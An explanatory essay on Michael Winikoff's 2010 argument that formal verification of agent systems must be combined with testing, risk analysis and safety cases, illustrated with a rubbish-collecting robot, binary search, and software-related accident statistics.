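# Michael Winikoff on the role of formal verification in assuring agent systems

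## What question did Winikoff ask, and what could agent verification do at the time?

An agent program senses its environment and chooses its own actions, for tasks such as steering a robot or assigning work to machines in a factory. Anyone who relies on such a program needs good reason to be confident that it will behave well. In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2010) asked how much of that confidence can come from formal verification, which is mathematical reasoning that covers every possible case. He concluded that formal verification is necessary but too narrow by itself, and that developers should combine it with testing, risk analysis and other evidence.

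Michael Winikoff, a computer scientist then at the University of Otago in New Zealand, released the work as a discussion paper in January 2010. It also appeared that year as the twelfth and last chapter (pages 353 to 383) of *Specification and Verification of Multi-agent Systems*, edited by Dastani, Hindriks and Meyer (2010). The two texts are nearly identical, and the details here come from the discussion paper, which is free to read. In the book's foreword, Wiebe van der Hoek calls it an axiom of the field that its tools are "mainly logical, or in any case formal", and remarks that one chapter "challenges this axiom". Several of the researchers whose work Winikoff reviews also wrote chapters in the book.

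### Beliefs, goals and plans

Much of this research concerns BDI agents, which programmers write in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are stored facts about the surroundings, desires are goals still to reach, and intentions are plans already under way. The programmer also writes a library of plans by hand. While running, a BDI agent of this kind chooses which of these plans to use and when, but it does not invent new ones.

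In AgentSpeak, a common language for such agents, a plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, give the example of a cleaning robot, r1, which searches a grid for garbage and carries what it finds to a second robot, r2, at an incinerator. One of r1's plans reads:

    +garbage(r1) : checking(slots) <- !stop(check); !take(garb,r2); !continue(check).

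The trigger, before the colon, is a new belief that there is garbage on r1's square. The condition, between the colon and the arrow, is that r1 is still searching. The three steps after the arrow are to break off the search, take the garbage to r2, and resume the search. Each step has an exclamation mark because it is a goal, which triggers further plans. The condition matters because an earlier version of the program lacked it, and r1 then behaved inconsistently whenever it passed a second piece of garbage while delivering the first.

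In each cycle, the interpreter that runs the program reads incoming messages, updates the beliefs, takes the next event in the queue, looks for a plan whose trigger and condition fit, and carries out one step of one intention. When several agents run at different speeds, their steps can interleave in a great many ways.

### Assurance, verification and the logic of time

Winikoff uses "assurance" for the whole process of gaining confidence that a system will behave appropriately in use, and he admits that the term is broad and somewhat imprecise. Where there is a clear specification of what the system must do, the standard terms are verification, which means checking that the program meets the specification, and validation, which means checking that the specification matches what the users need. He notes that a clear specification does not always exist.

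The traditional way to check a program is to test it by running it on selected cases and looking at the results. Formal verification covers every case. Its two main methods are proving a theorem about the program and model checking, in which a computer automatically searches all possible executions of a system (or of a model of it) for one that breaks a stated property.

The properties usually concern what happens over time, so researchers write them in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. "Always p", written □p, is true of an execution if p holds at every moment from now on. "Eventually p", written ◇p, is true if p holds now or at some later moment. Safety requirements tend to take the first form (the robot never leaves the grid) and goals the second (the grid is clean at last). The two also combine. For the garbage robots, Bordini and colleagues wrote a requirement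 that amounts to this:

□ (r1 believes there is garbage on its square → ◇ there is garbage on r2's square)

They took the formula for a valid requirement, but it was false. Suppose r1 brings the last piece of garbage to r2, and r2 burns it immediately. Because r1's beliefs are one update behind, it still believes for a moment that garbage is lying there, although no garbage will ever appear on r2's square again. The robots had behaved as intended, so the mistake was in the formula. The search for a program error had instead found a failure of validation, which is useful, but one can't count on a model checker to do this.

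### Why industry hesitated

Agents appealed to manufacturers because they were flexible, but that flexibility also made them hard to test. Winikoff quotes a 2006 review of commercial applications by Munroe and colleagues, which described extensive testing as mandatory but difficult because agent systems "explore realms of behaviour outside people's expectations and often yield surprises".

His manufacturing evidence comes from Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial control systems. Hall, Staron and Vrba (2005), in *Holonic and Agent-Based Control*, describe the company's first industrial agent project, at a mill that rolls hot steel into rods and cools them in a row of water boxes. The operators' recipes named particular boxes, so one broken box could block an order even when the others could have done the job. In the agent version, each box assessed its own condition and bid for a share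 of the cooling. A simulation then checked whether the bids together gave the right temperature curve, and if not, the boxes bid again.

Although the system did very well in all its tests, Rockwell allowed it only to recommend a configuration to the human operator, because direct control was too risky for people and equipment. To release it for production, the engineers would have had to test every steel recipe with every possible subset of cooling boxes. The number of subsets doubles with each box, so a hypothetical mill with ten boxes would need about a thousand tests per recipe.

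A second Rockwell project, a chilled-water system for US Navy ships, ran into a similar difficulty. The engineers gave each valve, chiller and load a few simple rules and relied on the combination to route water around battle damage. Hall and colleagues knew of no formal procedure for deriving the whole system's behaviour from such rules, and they concede that there was no guarantee it would work as desired. They used a simulation instead, which took at least as much effort to build as the control system.

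From this experience they drew four questions that a prospective customer faces. Winikoff picks out the question of whether anyone can guarantee that the agents' combined behaviour will meet all the requirements. The other three are whether an agent system can be designed to meet the requirements, whether it can compete on cost, and whether existing factory staff can run and maintain it. Assurance was therefore an obstacle, but better verification would not have resolved the question of cost.

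The evidence in Winikoff's introduction is also thinner than it looks, because two of his examples, the guarantee question and the steel mill, seem to come from the same company, though he cites a separate publication for each. He takes the sentence about testing all the recipes from a 2008 review by Michal Pěchouček and Vladimír Mařík. Almost the same sentence appears in the Rockwell engineers' own account, published earlier in *Holonic and Multi-Agent Systems for Manufacturing* (Mařík, Brennan and Pěchouček, 2005). Winikoff himself notes a case on the other side, also from the 2008 review, in which the developers of one negotiation system had no proof that it would avoid looping but were satisfied by practical experiments.

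### What researchers had verified by 2010

Formal verification was the natural alternative if testing could not cover the cases. Winikoff surveys it briefly, saying he means only to give the flavour of recent work. Most of that work used model checking, and much of it followed a pattern that Michael Wooldridge and colleagues had set in 2002. They designed a simple agent language, MABLE, and translated its programs into the input language of SPIN, an established general-purpose model checker. They also translated their claims about the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions, so that SPIN could check the programs against those claims.

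Bordini and colleagues did the same for AgentSpeak. SPIN can handle only a finite number of states, so in their restricted version, AgentSpeak(F), the user has to limit in advance how many beliefs an agent may have at once, how many events and messages may wait in its queues, and how many plans may be in progress. If a run exceeds one of these limits, the verification stops. Within the limits, SPIN tries every order in which the agents' steps can interleave.

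The garbage robot example shows the scale of the systems being verified. The grid was five squares by five, with two pieces of garbage placed at random and a robot arm that could fail to grip at most twice. Robot r1 had nine plans and r2 had one. For one of the six requirements, SPIN explored 333,413 states in about 66 seconds. The group had also written a translation into Java for use with another model checker, Java PathFinder, which took nearly 19 hours to do the same check. With the two pieces of garbage in fixed places, the Java check took 77 seconds, so random placement had made it almost 900 times longer.

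Researchers had ways to make verification faster. Winikoff mentions slicing, which removes the parts of a program that don't affect the property being checked. It saved around a quarter of the time on the two examples its inventors tried. By 2010 the group had moved on to AJPF, a model checker that accepts several BDI languages, and he says it was significantly more efficient than plain Java PathFinder. But he calls the programs it had checked "toy" programs. His example is six lines long and has three agents that use the contract net, a protocol in which one agent announces a task and others bid for it.

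Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues worked at a greater distance from program code. They modelled each agent, roughly speaking, as a finite state machine, and added to temporal logic an operator for what an agent knows. Winikoff was most interested in a 2009 paper by Jonathan Ezekiel and Lomuscio, who deliberately injected faults into a model and asked whether it recovered. They used a branching logic, in which A means "on every possible future", E means "on some possible future", G means "always" and F means "eventually". Writing φ for the desired property, they could then distinguish two requirements:

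- AG(injected → EFφ): after a fault, recovery always remains possible.
- AG(injected → AFφ): after a fault, the system always does recover in the end.

A system can meet the first requirement and still never recover in some executions, so a developer who picks the wrong letter may verify much less than they think. Winikoff thought the direction was promising and the work was preliminary. The researchers had checked a protocol for transmitting a single bit.

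Other groups used theorem proving. Steven Shapiro, Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque translated agent programs into the logic of PVS, a system that helps a person construct proofs, and verified properties of a simple meeting scheduler. Natasha Alechina and colleagues translated programs in a small language, SimpleAPL, into dynamic logic, which can express what holds after a program runs, and gave the result to an existing automatic prover. Their translation includes the agent's execution strategy, which determines whether it finishes one plan before starting the next or interleaves them. Winikoff counts this as a key contribution, since a property may hold under only one of the two strategies.

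The example program in Alechina's chapter of the book edited by Dastani and colleagues controls a vacuum cleaner that has two rooms to clean and whose battery runs out after one burst of suction. For simplicity, her group assumes that the agent's beliefs are always correct and its actions always succeed, which is a large assumption for a machine with sensors and a motor. They say that one could relax it by adding the state of the environment to the model.

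The survey ends with the work of Bruno Mermet and colleagues, who break each goal down into a tree of subgoals and prove the tree correct piece by piece. Such a proof that a robot works correctly on a grid holds for a grid of any size, whereas a model checker's search grows with every added square. But the method was laborious, since the proofs appear to have been done by hand, with software support left for later.

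### What Winikoff does not dispute

In *The Future of Agent-Based Software Engineering*, a position statement from 2008 or a little after, Winikoff had come close to saying that all this was too small to be of use. He called formal methods an obvious answer to the weakness of testing, but added that they needed much more research to become practical. In the same passage, he also raised a different kind of problem, asking what it even means for a system that manages a factory to be "functioning correctly".

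Winikoff's 2010 argument starts from that second problem. He asks whether "the eventual outcomes" of the verification research of the time are likely to meet the need for assurance, so he allows for better tools than existed when he wrote. A model checker that could handle a whole factory would not by itself settle the question. He does not want to rely on testing instead, because he considers it insufficient in general for systems of this kind. The paper, he writes, "doesn't question whether formal methods should be used", since he thinks they clearly have a role.

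Winikoff questions what he calls the "traditional (narrow) view of verification", in which the researcher starts with a program and a formal specification, shows that the program meets the specification, and stops. This view leaves out where the specification came from, the people who will work with the system, and the hardware it will run on. To show how much can go wrong in those areas, he chose an example small enough to prove correct on a single page, a robot that collects rubbish on a grid.

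## Why did he think that a proof of correctness is not enough?

Winikoff's robot works on a square grid on which some squares hold rubbish and some hold bins. It has to put all the rubbish in the bins. Winikoff describes the situation with a few quantities:

- m(ℓ) is the amount of rubbish really on square ℓ, a whole number.
- v(ℓ) is the robot's view of that amount. It is a number, or the symbol ⊥ if the robot knows nothing about the square.
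- h is the load the robot is holding, and c is the most it can hold.
- b is the set of squares with bins, which the robot knows from the start.

The robot can move to any square in one step, sense the square it is on (which copies m into v there), pick up rubbish, and drop its load at a bin. It picks up all the rubbish on the square or as much as it has room for, whichever is less. The model adds this amount to h and subtracts it from both m and v. So after picking up, the robot works out what should be left by subtraction instead of sensing the square again.

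Its program has four behaviours:

1. If it holds nothing and sees no rubbish on its square, it explores. It goes to a square where it knows of rubbish or, failing that, to one it has not seen. If its view of every square is zero, it stops.
2. If it holds nothing and its view shows rubbish on its square, it picks up.
3. If it is carrying rubbish and is not at a bin, it moves to one.
4. If it is carrying rubbish and is at a bin, it drops the load.

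It also senses whenever it stands on a square it knows nothing about. The goal is that h = 0 and v(ℓ) = 0 for every square.

### The proof

To prove that the robot always reaches this goal, Winikoff defines a number M that measures how much work remains:

M = h/2 + the sum of w(ℓ) over all squares

Here w(ℓ) is v(ℓ) if the robot has a view of the square and N + 1 otherwise, where N is the most rubbish any square holds at the start. An unseen square therefore always counts for more than a seen one, and M is zero exactly when the robot has reached its goal.

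Suppose that N is 3, one unseen square holds 2 units of rubbish, and the robot can carry 2 units and has dealt with the rest of the grid. M starts at 4. When the robot senses the square, the square counts for 2 instead of 4, so M is 2. When it picks up the rubbish, the square counts for 0 and the load counts for half of 2, so M is 1. When it drops the load at a bin, M is 0. The load counts by half because otherwise picking up the rubbish would only move 2 units from one part of the sum to another, and M would stay at 2.

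Moving doesn't change M, but the robot never moves twice in a row. After each move, it picks up rubbish, senses a square it hasn't seen, or drops its load in a bin (sensing first if it hasn't seen the bin's square). So M keeps falling, by at least a half each time. Since M can't fall below zero, the robot must eventually reach its goal.

### How the robot fails

The argument seems sound, but it depends on the unstated assumption that v(ℓ) equals m(ℓ) wherever the robot has any view. The assumption holds if the robot starts with no information and nothing else changes the grid. It can fail if somebody gives the robot an old map, a sensor misreads, the gripper misses, or a person drops litter on a square the robot has already cleaned. Winikoff observed all the resulting failures when he ran the program from a very large number of starting positions, and each follows from the rules.

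Suppose a square has rubbish on it but the robot's view of it is zero. The robot senses only squares it knows nothing about, so it never checks this one. Once its view of every other square is also zero, it stops with rubbish still on the grid. The proof still strictly holds, because M is zero and the robot has reached the goal as written. The mistake is in the goal, which concerns the robot's view when it should concern the rubbish. Winikoff says so later in the paper.

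The same kind of mistake has caused a real accident. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Jackson (2009) describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. To prevent the use of reverse thrust in the air, its software was required to disable reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft aquaplaned on the wet runway, the wheels did not turn, and it ran off the end of the runway. By Jackson's account, which he calls simplified, the software met this requirement.

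Suppose that the robot's view shows rubbish on a square that is really empty. The robot arrives and tries to pick it up. The amount it takes is zero, so nothing changes, the same rule applies again, and the robot repeats the action forever. (Winikoff blames plan 3, which carries a load to a bin, but the robot holds nothing, so the plan that repeats must be plan 2, for picking up.) The proof does fail in this case, because it relies on every pick-up making M smaller.

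The oddest results come when the robot's view is too low but not zero. Say a square holds 3 units and the robot's view is 1. What happens then depends on how much it can carry:

| Capacity | Picks up | Really left | Robot's view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | It treats the square as clean and leaves 2 units behind. |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | It senses again, finds the last unit and finishes the job. |
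| 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 | It eventually halts with an error because no plan fits. |

With capacity 2, the robot recovers by luck, because Winikoff's implementation happened to store "unknown" as −1, so a wrong subtraction made the square look like one the robot had never seen. With capacity 3, the square really is clean, but the program has no rule for an amount of −2. If that square has no bin, the robot cleans the rest of the grid and then halts with an error, although no rubbish is left.

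The remaining failure can occur even when the robot's view of the grid is correct. If the grid has rubbish but no bins, the robot picks some up and then cannot choose a bin to go to. The proof shows that M falls whenever the robot acts, but not that the robot always has an action available.

A formal proof would solve only part of this problem. Winikoff deliberately gave an informal proof. He thought informal proofs more typical of practice, and noted that agent programs in real languages usually have no tools for checking formal ones. A proof checker would have rejected the claim that every pick-up reduces M until somebody added the condition that v matches m. That would help, because the assumption would then be explicit. But no proof checker can determine whether a particular robot's sensors satisfy that condition. And if the robot's only mistake is to treat some dirty squares as clean,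 even a fully formal proof would succeed, because the goal is stated only in terms of v. Winikoff lists further assumptions of the same sort, for example that paths are never blocked, robots never break down and navigation is perfect.

### What should the specification require?

Correcting the goal to "eventually there is no rubbish on any square", or ◇(m(ℓ) = 0 for every ℓ), removes one mistake but leaves two others. The formula demands too much, because no program can satisfy it if a wall blocks off part of the grid, or if a robot that needs fuel cannot carry enough to reach a distant corner. The robot should only have to succeed where possible. Winikoff points out that what is possible also depends on the program, since a robot that refuels before a long trip can manage jobs that would strand one that waits until its tank is low.

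He tries to express "where possible" in dynamic logic, in which [A]G means that G must hold after the actions A. Write I for the assumptions about the starting situation and P for the robot's program. The simple requirement is I → [P]G, meaning that from any permitted start the program achieves the goal. His repaired version is:

(I ∧ ∃A [A]G) → [P]G

The formula requires the program to achieve the goal if the starting assumptions hold and some sequence of actions A would achieve it. If no sequence would work, the formula requires nothing.

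This still isn't right, as Winikoff shows with a small example. A large prize is behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one. Some action certainly wins the prize, so the formula requires the agent to win. But the agent can't tell which door to open, and a program that picks the left door fails whenever the prize is behind the right one. Under the formula, success counts as possible if somebody who knew everything could succeed. Winikoff believes this could be fixed by representing the information available to the agent, but he leaves that aside. The fix would take some work, because agents like the robot gather information as they go. The formula would have to compare the program with strategies in which the agent looks first and then decides, rather than with fixed lists of actions.

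"Eventually" is also too weak a requirement, because it allows any delay. Winikoff contrasts his robot with a printer queue, where jobs normally finish in good time as long as nothing deadlocks. A cleaning robot or a factory scheduler can avoid deadlock and still take far too long. A fixed time limit wouldn't work either, since a reasonable time depends on how much rubbish there is and where it lies. He suggests one possible requirement, that the robot's sequence of actions be worse than the best possible one by no more than some fixed factor.

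The difficulty with the two doors arises here too. If the grid is already clean and the goal concerns the real rubbish, the best sequence is to do nothing, which has a cost of zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so a robot that must look around to find out that the grid is clean would fail the requirement.

Winikoff uses his formulas to show that a specification gets much more complicated once it reflects what people need from an agent, though he does not insist on the formulas themselves. He expected the complicated version to be harder to verify, but had not tested this.

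### A proof that missed a bug for two decades

Ordinary programs can also depend on hidden assumptions, and Winikoff's best-known example is binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Jon Bentley presented the method in a 1983 column on writing correct programs in Communications of the ACM, and proved his version correct. More than twenty years later, as Joshua Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006), a user's program crashed because of a bug in the version Bloch had written for the Java library, and Bentley's version had the same bug.

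The mistake is in the line that finds the middle, which adds the lowest and highest positions still being searched and divides by two. A standard Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the two positions are 1.1 billion and 1.2 billion, their sum exceeds this limit and wraps around to a negative number, so the program looks for an entry at a negative position. This can happen only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which Bloch says were inconceivable in the 1980s. Halving the difference between the positions and adding the result to the lower one avoids the error.

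The proof was correct for mathematical whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Programmers have argued over whether to blame the algorithm or the machine's integers, according to the online article *a survey of binary search*. Either way, a proof about the machine's integers would have failed at that line, so the example also supports making proofs more detailed.

The bug in Bentley's program gives less support to the idea that testing makes up for what a proof leaves out. Winikoff quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users of one of his programs, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". But Bloch says that Bentley tested his program after proving it correct, and the tests did not reveal the bug either, because nobody then was searching lists long enough to trigger it.

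### How many deaths come from software errors?

Even a perfect proof would cover only the program. Winikoff cites Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology, who counted roughly 1,100 accidental deaths up to 1992 in which a computer was a causal factor. MacKenzie attributed over 90 per cent of them to faulty interaction between people and computers, often because of poor interfaces or organisational failings, and another 4 per cent to physical faults such as electromagnetic interference. Software errors caused at most 3 per cent, or thirty deaths. Winikoff concludes that checking code against its specification would not have prevented the other 97 per cent.

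The count only weakly supports such an exact figure. Winikoff follows Jackson, who writes that coding errors were to blame "only 3% of the time", but MacKenzie counted deaths, not accidents. Twenty-eight of the thirty people died in one event in 1991, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile aimed at a US barracks in Saudi Arabia. The other two died from overdoses given by a radiation therapy machine. Without the Patriot failure, the share would be about 0.2 per cent.

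Like the binary search, the Patriot battery relied on a hidden assumption about numbers. According to *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025), it counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied by 0.1, which its hardware could store only approximately. After more than 100 hours of continuous running, its clock was off by about a third of a second, enough to misplace the missile by several hundred metres.

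Jackson cautions that the low share may partly reflect the work programmers already put into getting code right, in which case it does not show that the work is unimportant. He adds that flaws in code cause a much higher proportion of security failures than of safety failures.

MacKenzie's 90 per cent is also weak evidence about autonomous systems, because his count comes from a time when people made most of the decisions and computers informed them. Deaths caused by a pilot misreading a display fall into his largest category. If a program makes the decision, there may be no display to misread and nobody able to catch a bad choice, so the software and its design would probably cause a larger share of the deaths.

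Winikoff knew of no analysis later than 1992, and the newer evidence does not really replace MacKenzie's. The closest is *FAIL* (2024), which used a language model to sort news reports of 2,457 software failures from 2010 to 2022. People died in 5 per cent of them, against 1.2 per cent in an earlier study of failures from 1980 to 2012. But these are percentages of incidents rather than deaths, and one incident can have several causes, so they don't divide deaths among causes as MacKenzie's figures do. The method was also weakest at identifying causes outside the software, which matter most here. When two human analysts listed those causes, they agreed on only 40 per cent of the facts, and the model found 68 per cent of the facts they settled on.

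Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a software death. For the Therac-25 radiation machine, MacKenzie counts two deaths, a list in the trade magazine Baseline has three, and Bernardi and colleagues count six. Baseline also includes the 159 people who died in 1995 when an airliner hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia. Investigators found that the flight software had given the pilots insufficient and conflicting information, which MacKenzie would probably have called faulty interaction. Shape of Code's *The 520'th post* examined 44 US aviation accident reports from 2000 to 2005 that mentioned software, and found none that blamed it. Jackson noted in 2009 that no government agency kept a record of deaths related to software.

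Bernardi and colleagues list 346 deaths in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, among examples they chose for teaching and not as a full count. Adding these deaths to MacKenzie's total and classing them as software deaths would raise the software share from 3 per cent to about 26. Yet Bernardi and colleagues attribute the crashes to a single point of failure in the flight-control system, which is a design fault. Programmers can implement such a design without any coding error, and a proof that the code meets its specification would then succeed.

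## How did he propose to combine proof, testing and other evidence?

Winikoff thought that testing was not enough in general, although he had seen the robot's failures by running the program. Agents often run at the same time, which makes timing errors hard to find. Each agent also chooses among plans as it runs, so there are far too many possible behaviours to test.

He also pointed out that testing the parts of a system separately doesn't test the whole. Suppose a robot has to pick up rubbish and take it to a bin, and each half of the job passes its tests. If every delivery test began with a light load, the tests give little evidence of what happens when the robot picks up a heavy one. Proofs about the parts, however, can be combined. If picking up provably succeeds and leaves a load within the robot's capacity, and delivery provably succeeds with any such load, then the whole job succeeds.

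### How many behaviours are there to test?

In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many behaviours a BDI agent can have by counting the paths through a goal-plan tree. Each goal in the tree branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into its sub-goals. A path is one complete sequence of actions, including any that fail.

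An agent might have a goal with two plans, one consisting of action a and the other of action b. If the agent gives up as soon as a plan fails, it can succeed in two ways, by doing a or by doing b. But most BDI platforms let an agent try its remaining plans after a failure. It can then also succeed by doing b after a fails, or a after b fails, which makes four ways to succeed. It can fail in two ways, since it can try the plans in either order.

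Now suppose that a larger plan has two such goals as sub-goals, with one action before them, one between them and one after them. It can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at five points:

- at the opening action, in 1 way
- at the first sub-goal, in 2 ways
- at the middle action, in 4 ways, one for each way of achieving the first sub-goal
- at the second sub-goal, in 4 × 2 = 8 ways
- at the last action, in 4 × 4 = 16 ways

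That makes 31 ways to fail. A goal with two of these larger plans can succeed in 2 × 16 ways at the first attempt and 2 × 31 × 16 ways at the second, or 1,024 in all. With one more layer of goals and plans, the number of ways to succeed is 6,332,669,231,104. This tree contains only 62 actions, and without failure handling it would have 128 successful paths. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths.

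These trees are more regular than real programs, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a tree from a workflow system at the carmaker Daimler. It had 57 goals and between about a trillion and 300 million trillion successful paths, depending on how many actions they assumed in each lowest-level plan.

Turning off failure handling would make agents easier to test but much less reliable. Suppose an agent has a tree of goals and plans four layers deep, with three plans for each goal and three sub-goals in each plan, and every action independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing. The agent then fails at its main goal 98 per cent of the time without failure handling, and less than 1 per cent of the time with it.

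The huge number of paths matters only if testers need to cover every one. A fault that appears on many paths may take only a few tests to find. Winikoff and Cranefield defend this strict standard by arguing that an agent's history matters, since a plan may work at the start of a job but fail after another plan has stopped halfway.

In a follow-up, *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) tried a weaker standard, which requires the tests to follow every branch of the program at least once but not in every combination. The tree with 62 actions then needs only 141 tests. He accepts that this is feasible, but notes that testers generally treat the standard as a minimum. Under this standard, BDI programs needed more tests than ordinary programs at three of the four sizes he compared, when the ordinary programs had a realistic number of exception handlers (their usual way of dealing with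 failures). So the evidence that agents are harder to test is fairly good, but whether testing them is infeasible depends on the standard.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

Winikoff's tentative 2010 proposal has two parts. One is to treat assurance as risk management. Developers should ask what could go wrong, including human error, and build an error model that lists the failures the system has to cope with. They should then match the evidence to the risks, using stronger and more expensive evidence for dangerous failures than for minor ones.

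Much of this comes from Jackson, who also wanted developers to state requirements in real-world terms. For a radiation machine, the requirement should concern the dose the patient receives, not just the dose the software calculates. Somebody then has to check how the calculated dose becomes a real one. Similarly, the cleaning robot's goal should be about the rubbish on the grid instead of the robot's view of it.

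The evidence then goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Winikoff draws on two versions. John Rushby, a computer scientist, wanted a formal argument that the safety claim follows from the system and its stated assumptions, with software to monitor whether those assumptions hold while the system runs. Bishop and colleagues derived safety goals from an analysis of hazards and supported each goal with whatever evidence suited it, such as a formal proof, a calculation of probabilities, or a record of how carefully people built the system. Several British standards had adopted safety cases by 2010.

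Formal methods can also cover some human error. Rushby and his colleagues modelled both a cockpit system and the pilot's understanding of it, then used a model checker to look for situations in which the two differed, such as when the pilot would be wrong about the system's mode. Winikoff found little work of this kind on agents. The main exception he discusses is Bordini and colleagues' study of teams of people and software agents on space missions.

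Winikoff did not build a safety case for his robot. He says that doing so would have led developers to the correct goal, and that listing what the software relies on would have made them ask why the robot's view should match reality. That is plausible, but he already knew about both problems, so the example doesn't show that a team without this knowledge would have found them.

### Linking tests to a proof

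Winikoff worked out the other half of his proposal in more detail and tried it on the robot. Testing usually runs the real code on a few cases, while a proof usually covers every case of an abstract model. If their results differ, the cause could be either the choice of cases or the model. He therefore classified methods by what they examine and how much they cover:

| | Selected cases | Every case within small limits | Every case |
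|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Testing | Systematic enumeration | (none) |
| Abstract model | Animation | Shallow scope | Model checking, proof |

Animation means executing a specification on chosen examples. Systematic enumeration runs the program from every starting state within small limits, and shallow scope does much the same with a model. The hope in both cases is that most errors already appear in small examples, which researchers had found to be true of a range of models. The table has no method for covering every case of running code. Java PathFinder comes close, but it needs some approximations. (Winikoff's own table also has a row for very abstract methods, which treat a program's behaviour as a dynamical system.)

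He then linked testing to proof through three comparisons, each of which changes only one thing:

1. Compare selected tests of the code with systematic enumeration of the code. If enumeration finds errors that the tests miss, there are too few tests. If the tests find errors that enumeration misses, its limits are too narrow.
2. Compare enumeration of the code with enumeration of the model. If they find different errors, the model and the code don't match.
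3. Compare enumeration of the model with the proof. If enumeration finds an error that the proof rules out, the proof has a hidden assumption or a mistake.

For the code, he used a two-by-two grid. Each square could hold from 0 to 3 units of rubbish, and the robot's view of it could be any of those amounts or "unknown". That gives 20 combinations for each square and 160,000 for the grid. He also varied the capacity and initial load (14 combinations), the number of bins (four options) and the robot's starting square (four options). Multiplied together, these give 35,840,000 starting states, and the computer ran them all in just under 44 minutes.

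The runs produced four types of error: stopping too early, repeating a useless pick-up, recovering by luck, and halting because no plan fitted. A separate run without bins produced a fifth type.

Winikoff then tried random tests. A hundred of them found only the first two types of error, but a thousand found all four in less than half a second. The last type was rare because it needed a particular combination of rubbish, view and capacity, and nine out of ten views in the random tests started as unknown.

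For the second comparison, he wrote an abstract model in the logic language Prolog, based directly on his original description of the robot. Its errors matched those of the code, except that the model rejected negative amounts immediately, so the lucky recovery and the halt appeared as the same error. All the errors disappeared when he required at least one bin and a robot that started with no views, which were the assumptions missing from his proof. With these added, the proof could extend the result to grids of any size, which enumeration could not do.

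The thousand random tests found the same four types of error as the enumeration and took about a five-thousandth of the time. The enumeration gave a reason to believe that the tests had missed nothing within the limits, but it is practical only for very small systems. By the same arithmetic, a three-by-three grid has about 580 trillion starting states, which would have taken his computer more than 1,300 years to check. For larger systems, a developer has to trust that small examples are enough.

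### Finding the slowest cases

Enumeration had a clearer advantage over random tests when Winikoff asked how far the robot travels. He kept the two missing assumptions, which left 57,344 starting states on the grid of four squares. He counted each move to a neighbouring square as 1 and each diagonal move as 2. The robot travelled 6.18 on average and 10 or less in 93 per cent of the runs, but in four cases it travelled 26.

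In these cases, the robot can carry only one unit, there is one bin, and each of the other three squares holds 3 units. The robot starts with a full load on the square diagonally opposite the bin, so it travels 2 to deliver that load. It then makes three round trips to each of the other squares, which adds 6 + 6 + 12 = 24. There are four such cases because the bin's own square can hold 0 to 3 units, and clearing it takes no travel.

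A thousand starting states picked uniformly at random would have about a 7 per cent chance of including one of the four. On a grid of six squares, the maximum was 56, again in four cases, out of 917,504.

In the same study, he tested two changes to the program. When the robot always went to the nearest suitable square, the average distance on the smaller grid fell to 5.35. When it collected rubbish until it was full before going to a bin, a change he had intended as an improvement, the average rose slightly to 6.23. Neither change reduced the maximum.

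Across his experiments, the longest distance the robot travelled was between 3.8 and 4.95 times the average, and he treats this as a bound on how much worse the rare cases are. The bound covers only the grids he tried. His proof shows that the robot finishes but not how far it travels, so it cannot extend the bound to larger grids.

### How much confidence does this give?

Agreement between two checks is weak evidence if both rest on the same assumption. Winikoff's code, model and proof are all based on the assumption that the robot's path is always clear and that it never breaks down, so comparing them cannot reveal that a real robot might get stuck. The comparisons did reveal another assumption, that the robot's view matches reality, but only because he had included starting states in which the two differed. He calls the result "end-to-end evidence", but it involves no physical robot.

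His runs also varied only the starting state and included no faults after the robot had started. This is less of a limitation than it seems, because the robot's next action depends only on its current situation, and a single missed grip usually leaves it in a situation already among the starting states. But repeated faults could keep the robot busy forever, for example if its gripper always missed. The basic program also chooses at random among suitable squares, so one run from each starting state doesn't cover every route.

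Winikoff claimed only "some confidence" from the exercise. For future work, he asked how much confidence that was and whether anyone could measure it. He also wanted to try the method on a larger and more realistic example.

Later researchers added a physical robot to this kind of comparison. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues studied BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands a person a table leg while the two assemble a table. The robot must check that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. It should let go only if all three conditions hold within a time limit.

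They examined the handover in three ways. They used PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely a system is to meet a requirement, to search a model of about 300 lines that they had written by hand. They ran the robot's real code in a simulator with a simulated person, and they experimented with the physical robot. The main requirement was that 95 per cent of handovers should succeed in a factory, or 60 per cent in a research laboratory. They chose a success rate because yes-or-no answers can agree even when the models behind them differ in important ways. Comparing success rates is therefore more sensitive than Winikoff's comparison, which matched types of error.

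When the results disagreed, Webster and colleagues looked for a mistake in a model of the system, their version of the requirement, or the software tools. They corrected it and repeated the checks until all three methods agreed. Experiments are especially useful for correcting guesses, because a model checker can calculate what follows from an assumed figure but can't determine whether the figure is correct. For example, without measurements, the researchers had first assumed that each of the robot's three sensors was right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right on a single reading only about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³), although the robot can try again until time runs out.

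The method gives weaker evidence when researchers adjust their models until the results match than when unadjusted checks agree. They would then need new experiments to test the corrected models. The PRISM model also assumed a person who never lost interest and always looked, pulled and placed a hand correctly. Webster and colleagues chose this as the typical case and note that other users could change it, but it leaves out the human error that Winikoff wanted assurance to cover.

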